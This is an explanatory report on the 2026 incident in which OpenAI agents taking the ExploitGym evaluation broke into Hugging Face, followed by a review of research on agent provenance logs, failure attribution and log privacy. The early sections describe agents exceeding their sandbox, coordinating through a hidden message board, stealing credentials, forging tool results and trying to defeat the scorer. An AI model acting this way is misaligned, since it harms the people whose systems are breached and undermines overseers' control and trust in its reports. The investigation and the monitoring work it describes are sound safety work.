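After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators established whose agents they were and roughly how many took part. The investigators were less certain what the agents were trying to do. The agents left plenty of records, but each company held only part of them, and OpenAI's staff saw several warnings without connecting them.

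Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. It could describe the attack in detail because it had rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company did this with an open-weight model on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. The events showed that an AI agent was at work but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging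 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Nothing connected the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

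Those matches settled the attribution question nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Neither company could have answered it alone. They had no shared run identifier to search for, so they relied on details that happened to appear in both sets of records.

### Warnings that nobody connected

Much earlier, around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The board was in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared.

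On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

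Staff had read some of the alerts but had not linked them or passed them on, so missing records were not the main cause of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had mostly monitored the written reasoning of agents doing internal coding work, not of those in research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents had set up a new message board by 8 July and reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. However, OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, which would make that incident easier to detect.

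METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the activity, and none in which an agent tried to.

### Counting the agents

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

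METR concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents chose their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and began to sign their messages. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but became more confident once it could trace messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

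How much METR could trace depended on which transcripts OpenAI provided:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | That most of the activity was missing; OpenAI later estimated that the set held about 30% |
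| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Most of the sequence of events, and the existence of forged tool results |

OpenAI had selected the 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the final set, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the main board. This broader search was easier for an outsider to check because it didn't depend on OpenAI's view of which events mattered.

To measure how complete the final set of transcripts was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in it. It found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the likely agent behind another six. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Few companies could run this check, because few have a second record of what their agents did.

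### What the agents were trying to do

METR says the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test. OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, the same explanation Fortune (2026) had given in July. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

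To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. METR argues that a stolen answer key would have added little, because within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. To get past that check, they needed to know how the scorer worked.

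As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running the check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting their flags. The check appeared only in the agents' reasoning and messages, so an investigator who looked only at OpenAI's test configuration would have missed that the agents were trying to defeat it.

METR also had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

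| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows overlap so much that METR and OpenAI may be describing the same agents with a different emphasis. When limited to one main reason per agent, the language model assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records to about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for anything useful.

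METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and there are reasons to doubt them. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised a malicious code submission without making clear that the submission was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the classifier's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

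Stated reasons can also differ from the actual ones. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so METR could not query it or test these reasons by rerunning it from a saved state.

The choice of tasks discussed on the board offers evidence of why agents used it, independent of their stated motives. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when their tasks were impossible or close to it. It doesn't show whether they wanted answers or a way to fool the scorer.

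METR's conclusion about the scorer seems the better supported of the two, because it explains why agents kept going when they could already produce their flags. But the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

### Gaps and forged results in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had forged. In one, the agent appears to run this command:

```
echo REAL; sleep
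```

An agent ran a command that should have printed `REAL`, but the transcript shows `SPOOFTEST`. The agent had interfered with the software that ran its commands, so the recorder stored a false result as genuine, and a hash chain wouldn't have caught this.

All the forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. METR missed these forgeries in its first search for deception and couldn't rule out subtler ones.

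OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's finding, but both could be true if the monitors read logs separate from the transcripts METR received.

The transcripts also had more ordinary gaps:

- **Lost activity.** When an agent's container reset, the recent part of its transcript disappeared. METR estimates that this removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts ended early.
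- **No times for individual actions.** METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running the `date` command. In tests, its estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.
- **No reason for the end of a run.** Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know.
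- **Little from before 7 July.** METR saw one earlier transcript and none of the messages from the board that the rebuild replaced. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild had erased those messages, although OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the old system's storage.

METR spent part of a short investigation reconstructing when each action happened and never established why the runs ended, though both would have been simple to record at the time.

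### What METR could not examine

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with METR. METR could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

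The agreed questions didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine this after serious incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI did its own review and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the relevant training runs went on, and that they had sometimes been rewarded for doing so. METR's investigation didn't cover these findings, so they rest on OpenAI's account.

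### Slower discoveries, and cases that never come to light

Two other discoveries in 2026 took longer. In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that dated back to April. In August, OpenAI learned of access to an Australian Medicare portal from June. The dates alone don't explain either delay. A company may have had no record of the activity, a record that nobody read, or a record that nobody connected to the organisation affected. We can distinguish these possibilities in the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI published what its staff saw and when.

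A handful of incidents also can't show how often agents do such things or how often logs are good enough to explain them. The companies disclosed these cases themselves, and Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. These cases therefore exclude any intrusion that neither side noticed.

Most organisations would not have had the same evidence, and would probably establish less when investigating their own agents. Because OpenAI built the models, it could provide their raw reasoning, which customers may never receive. It also had the resources to have other models read the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each.

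### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change is to use software to check more of the records it already keeps. It has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models, and aims to cover every run where a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

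OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run agents and introducing a common standard for monitoring accounts and networks across its research systems. New escalation rules will cover unauthorised communication between agents, which staff saw in May and June but did not stop.

These measures address the reasoning that no one read and the warnings that no one connected, but they do less to improve the record itself. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention recording the time of each action, saving activity that a container reset would erase, or checking tool results against a second recorder.

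## Do fuller records help reviewers, and what do they cost?

People may repair code better when they know an AI wrote it, though experiments have produced conflicting results. It is still unclear whether a full provenance record would help them more. Such a record takes a long time to read, and it copies personal data and secrets into a new place.

### Experiments with labels

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs with known bugs in the parts written by GitHub Copilot. The researchers told only half of the participants that Copilot had written those parts.

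| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Uses of search and code-tracing features per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect. The informed group fixed more bugs and reported more effort. It also searched the code more, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5% threshold. With so many measures and so few people, one or two results just under the threshold could easily be due to chance.

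Most people learned something new from the label. Of the 14 participants who weren't told that an AI wrote the code, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it.

Both groups also had some provenance information, because the comments in the programs were mostly the prompts that the researchers had given Copilot. Participants often looked back and forth between a comment and the code below it, apparently to check whether the two matched. Neither group had Copilot's reasons for writing the code as it did, and one participant pointed out that you can ask a human programmer about their ideas, "but I don't know how Copilot generates its code".

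A larger experiment found no similar benefit. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes with a machine label slightly less often.

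These results may not conflict. Tang's participants had up to 20 minutes per task to find and repair bugs, so a warning could change how they worked. A developer who only has to accept or reject a revision has less opportunity to act on one.

None of these experiments gave one group a label and another group the full provenance of the same change. Rahman and colleagues call for trials that compare labels alone with packages of evidence about the change and measure defects found, review time and reliance on AI-written tests. For now, the case for fuller records rests mainly on what reviewers say they need and what investigators have managed to reconstruct.

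### What reviewers say they need

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each person the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
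| Blocks a change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Wants a statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Wants a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wants an explicit statement of ownership | 16.3% | 33.9% |

For AI-written changes, reviewers still chose a statement of intent and constraints most often, which supports recording the rules an agent worked under. But many also wanted more detailed attribution and someone accountable for the change. An agent's own summary might not satisfy them. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

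These are reports of what people think they do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked a similar question about changes that had already passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation and 21 were more willing. The paper treats the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship because the question about AI came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

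*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from actual behaviour. It found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect missing information, worse code or greater suspicion, and a better record would help mainly with missing information.

Developers disagree about whether a reviewer should see the whole AI session. In the interviews by Exarhakos and colleagues, one developer thought the history would be too complicated to follow and didn't care how the author had prompted the AI if the code worked. Another thought the history would show which sections to examine more closely. The researchers' later test of EvoGraph didn't involve reviewers.

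Where the record appears may also matter, because reviewers are unlikely to search a separate monitoring system each time they review a routine change. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to put provenance where review happens and to test whether it survives the merge.

### LEDGER: from a claim to its evidence

A trace lists events in the order they happened, but a reviewer usually starts with the final result. Suppose an agent reports the hour at which air pollution peaks. The reviewer wants to know which table supports that claim, which command produced the table, and whether the agent checked it. A plain trace may contain all three answers hundreds of lines apart, with nothing to mark which lines matter.

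Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph:

1. The program saves the transcript unchanged and indexes its messages, tool calls and results. It marks any lines it doesn't recognise, so they don't silently disappear.
2. A language model groups related records into evidence nodes, such as a command together with its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
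3. The model groups the evidence nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting the data or validating a result.
4. It adds links of six types between the nodes.

The links could look like this in the air-pollution case:

| Link | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The request for hourly averages frames the analysis |
| `uses` | A step takes something as input | The script uses the sensor file |
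| `produces` | A step creates or changes something | The script produces a table and a plot |
| `informs` | A finding shapes a later step | The file's format informs the cleaning plan |
| `checked_by` | A later step tests a result | A preview command checks the plot |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim | The table supports the reported peak |

A reviewer can start at the claim, follow the links back to the table and the script, and open the original records at any point.

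Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent analyzed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software library was missing, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the checks on the final report.

In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The finished code contains a single function, but LEDGER's graph records the two stages and which test covered each. A reviewer could see from the graph that the first successful test run did not cover the safeguard.

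These cases show that the method can produce a useful graph, but not that it helps reviewers. Kim and colleagues didn't test it with outside reviewers and don't report how many of the graph's links are correct. They also leave for later work the question of whether LEDGER would build the same graph if run twice on the same session.

The saved records come from ordinary software that copies and indexes the transcript. Everything built on them is a language model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues say can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The `supports` links seem the riskiest, because a reviewer who follows a wrong one may stop looking. LEDGER reduces this risk by letting reviewers inspect the underlying records and its construction log.

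### Finding the step that went wrong

A failed run may contain hundreds of steps, and a single early decision may have caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing such runs by hand as extremely expensive and prone to inconsistency. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks to test whether software can find the faulty step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores for failure attribution. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step where the decisive mistake occurred. For agent accuracy, the method only has to identify the agent that made the mistake. If an agent makes the mistake at step 3 and the method picks step 9, where the same agent acted again, the answer counts toward agent accuracy but not step accuracy.

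Who&When, a common benchmark, has 184 annotated failed runs. *FALAT* (2026), a method published in June, follows the dependencies between steps. It reached a step accuracy of 46.0% on the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs, compared with 37.3% for CHIEF, an earlier method, with the same language model. Several newer methods appeared in October and November, so 46.0% may no longer be the best result.

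At that accuracy, a reviewer who read only the step the software named would miss the mistake more than half the time. An approximate answer can still save work. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the right one. In a 200-step run, a reviewer who trusted a method to within three steps would read seven steps instead of 200.

These benchmarks don't measure how accurate people are. If annotators decide after a failure which step was decisive, the benchmark treats their answers as correct and can't count their mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that such annotations are often ambiguous and may require expert knowledge of the task.

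A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this uncertainty. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They built 12,326 failed runs this way, each with a known cause. The errors are artificial, though, and may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

Some of these runs have several right answers even when the cause is known. *RecordRoute* (2026) therefore defines the correct answer as a set of acceptable agents and steps, and also requires the type of error. An audit log would need similar flexibility for a failure with two causes.

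### How much space records take

Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation takes about 560 KB to store as a series of checkpoints and 25 to 130 KB as an Agent Execution Record. The figures are for a stylised case, and they call the comparison preliminary. They plan to measure 100 real investigations.

The checkpoints are larger because each one repeats everything before it. If every step adds *m* kilobytes and the system saves a full copy after each of *n* steps, the total is:

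`m × n(n + 1) / 2`

If each checkpoint stores every step so far and each step adds *m* of data, ten steps take up 55*m*, so 560 KB would mean about 10 KB per step. A 100-step run would then need about 51 MB of checkpoints, but only 1 MB if the system stored each step once. Saving only the changes at each checkpoint would avoid most of this growth. Checkpoints also have a different use from reasoning summaries, because an investigator can restart an agent from a checkpoint but not from a summary.

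Including files makes checkpoints much larger. *RippleCP*'s checkpoints measured about 14 MB each. At that size, a company that ran 500 coding agents a day and kept ten full checkpoints from each would add 70 GB a day, or nearly 26 TB a year. Log text takes far less space, so a company might keep all of it but save restorable states only before important decisions.

### What the logs contain

A log can include anything the agent read. The log of an agent that handles a complaint could contain a customer's address, a password and a lawyer's confidential advice. People with no access to the original files might then read all three. Sharing the log with an outside auditor could also put the legal privilege protecting the advice at risk.

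The risk from secrets is real, as the stolen credentials in Hugging Face's logs showed.

Deleting the data later may conflict with a duty to keep it. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while EU data-protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. That right doesn't cover data that another law requires a company to keep. But because the Act doesn't list what most logs must contain, a company may struggle to show that it had to keep a particular prompt.

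Courts can order companies to hand over relevant records, and a company that expects a lawsuit may have to suspend its normal deletions. A detailed log could clear the company of blame, or it could contain an agent's remark that an action "may be illegal". Lawyers might present that remark as the reason for what followed, even though the reasons an agent states may not be the ones it acted on.

A detailed session history can also show how an employee works, including when a programmer started, what they didn't know and how often they had to ask again. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. Some developers are already reluctant to label their use of AI. If they expect managers to read their prompts, they may move to tools that the company doesn't log, which would make the record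 less complete.

### What each remedy loses

A recorder can redact sensitive material before writing an entry, so no copy of the log contains it. Software can recognise many passwords by their format, but is less likely to detect details that identify a customer only when combined.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. A redaction program might have removed the server name and storage account that helped connect the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. Jarmak recommends that systems that condense an agent's history keep an unaltered source record, because nobody can restore what a rewrite has removed. If a record is redacted as it is written, no unaltered copy exists.

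Vispute and Kadam instead let a company redact individual fields when it selects a record for long-term storage. This gives investigators more information in the first days after an incident, but the sensitive material stays in the log during that time.

Another option, used in the *Agent Audit Trail* draft, is to log only fingerprints of the content and store the content itself separately. If a customer asks the company to delete their content, it can do so without breaking the log's hash chain, but nobody could then repeat the run with the same input.

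Fingerprints don't hide short, predictable values well. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests a billion fingerprints a second would try them all in ten seconds. Adding a secret random value before computing each fingerprint prevents this. But two organisations that use different secret values can't compare their logs to see whether they dealt with the same account.

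A company can also keep one full record and show each reader only part of it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest what different readers need:

| Reader | What they need |
|---|---|
| Developer | Detailed steps, errors and the state of the system |
| Operator | Current risks and anything awaiting a decision |
| Auditor | Provenance, permissions and policy versions |
| User | Important actions and what can still be changed |
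| Someone else affected | The action that involved them, who was responsible and how to seek a correction |

Every view of a record should use the same identifier for an action, so that an auditor can trace a user's complaint to the right entry. Views limit casual access, but a court could still demand the full record, or an intruder could steal it. Someone also has to decide what each reader sees, and a short summary may omit the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision.

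Keeping fuller logs only for consequential actions would reduce every drawback of fuller records. A company might save the complete context before a payment or a database change and keep a brief entry for an ordinary file read. Rahman and colleagues propose something similar for code review but haven't tested it. They suggest short records for routine changes and more evidence for security, data migration and other risky work.

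An action's importance may become clear only later. A payment can go wrong because the agent misread a file forty steps earlier, when nothing seemed to be at stake. A log that recorded only the payment in detail would show the result of the mistake but not its source.

A company could avoid this by recording everything for a short time and keeping the full record of any run that turns out to matter. By default, the software for the Agent Execution Record stores at most 50 records for up to 14 days, and it lets people pin the ones they want to keep. Vispute and Kadam expect organisations to run hundreds of investigations a day, which would reach the 50-record limit within hours. The 14-day limit would also be too short for the billing report, whose outdated balances were discovered a month after the change.
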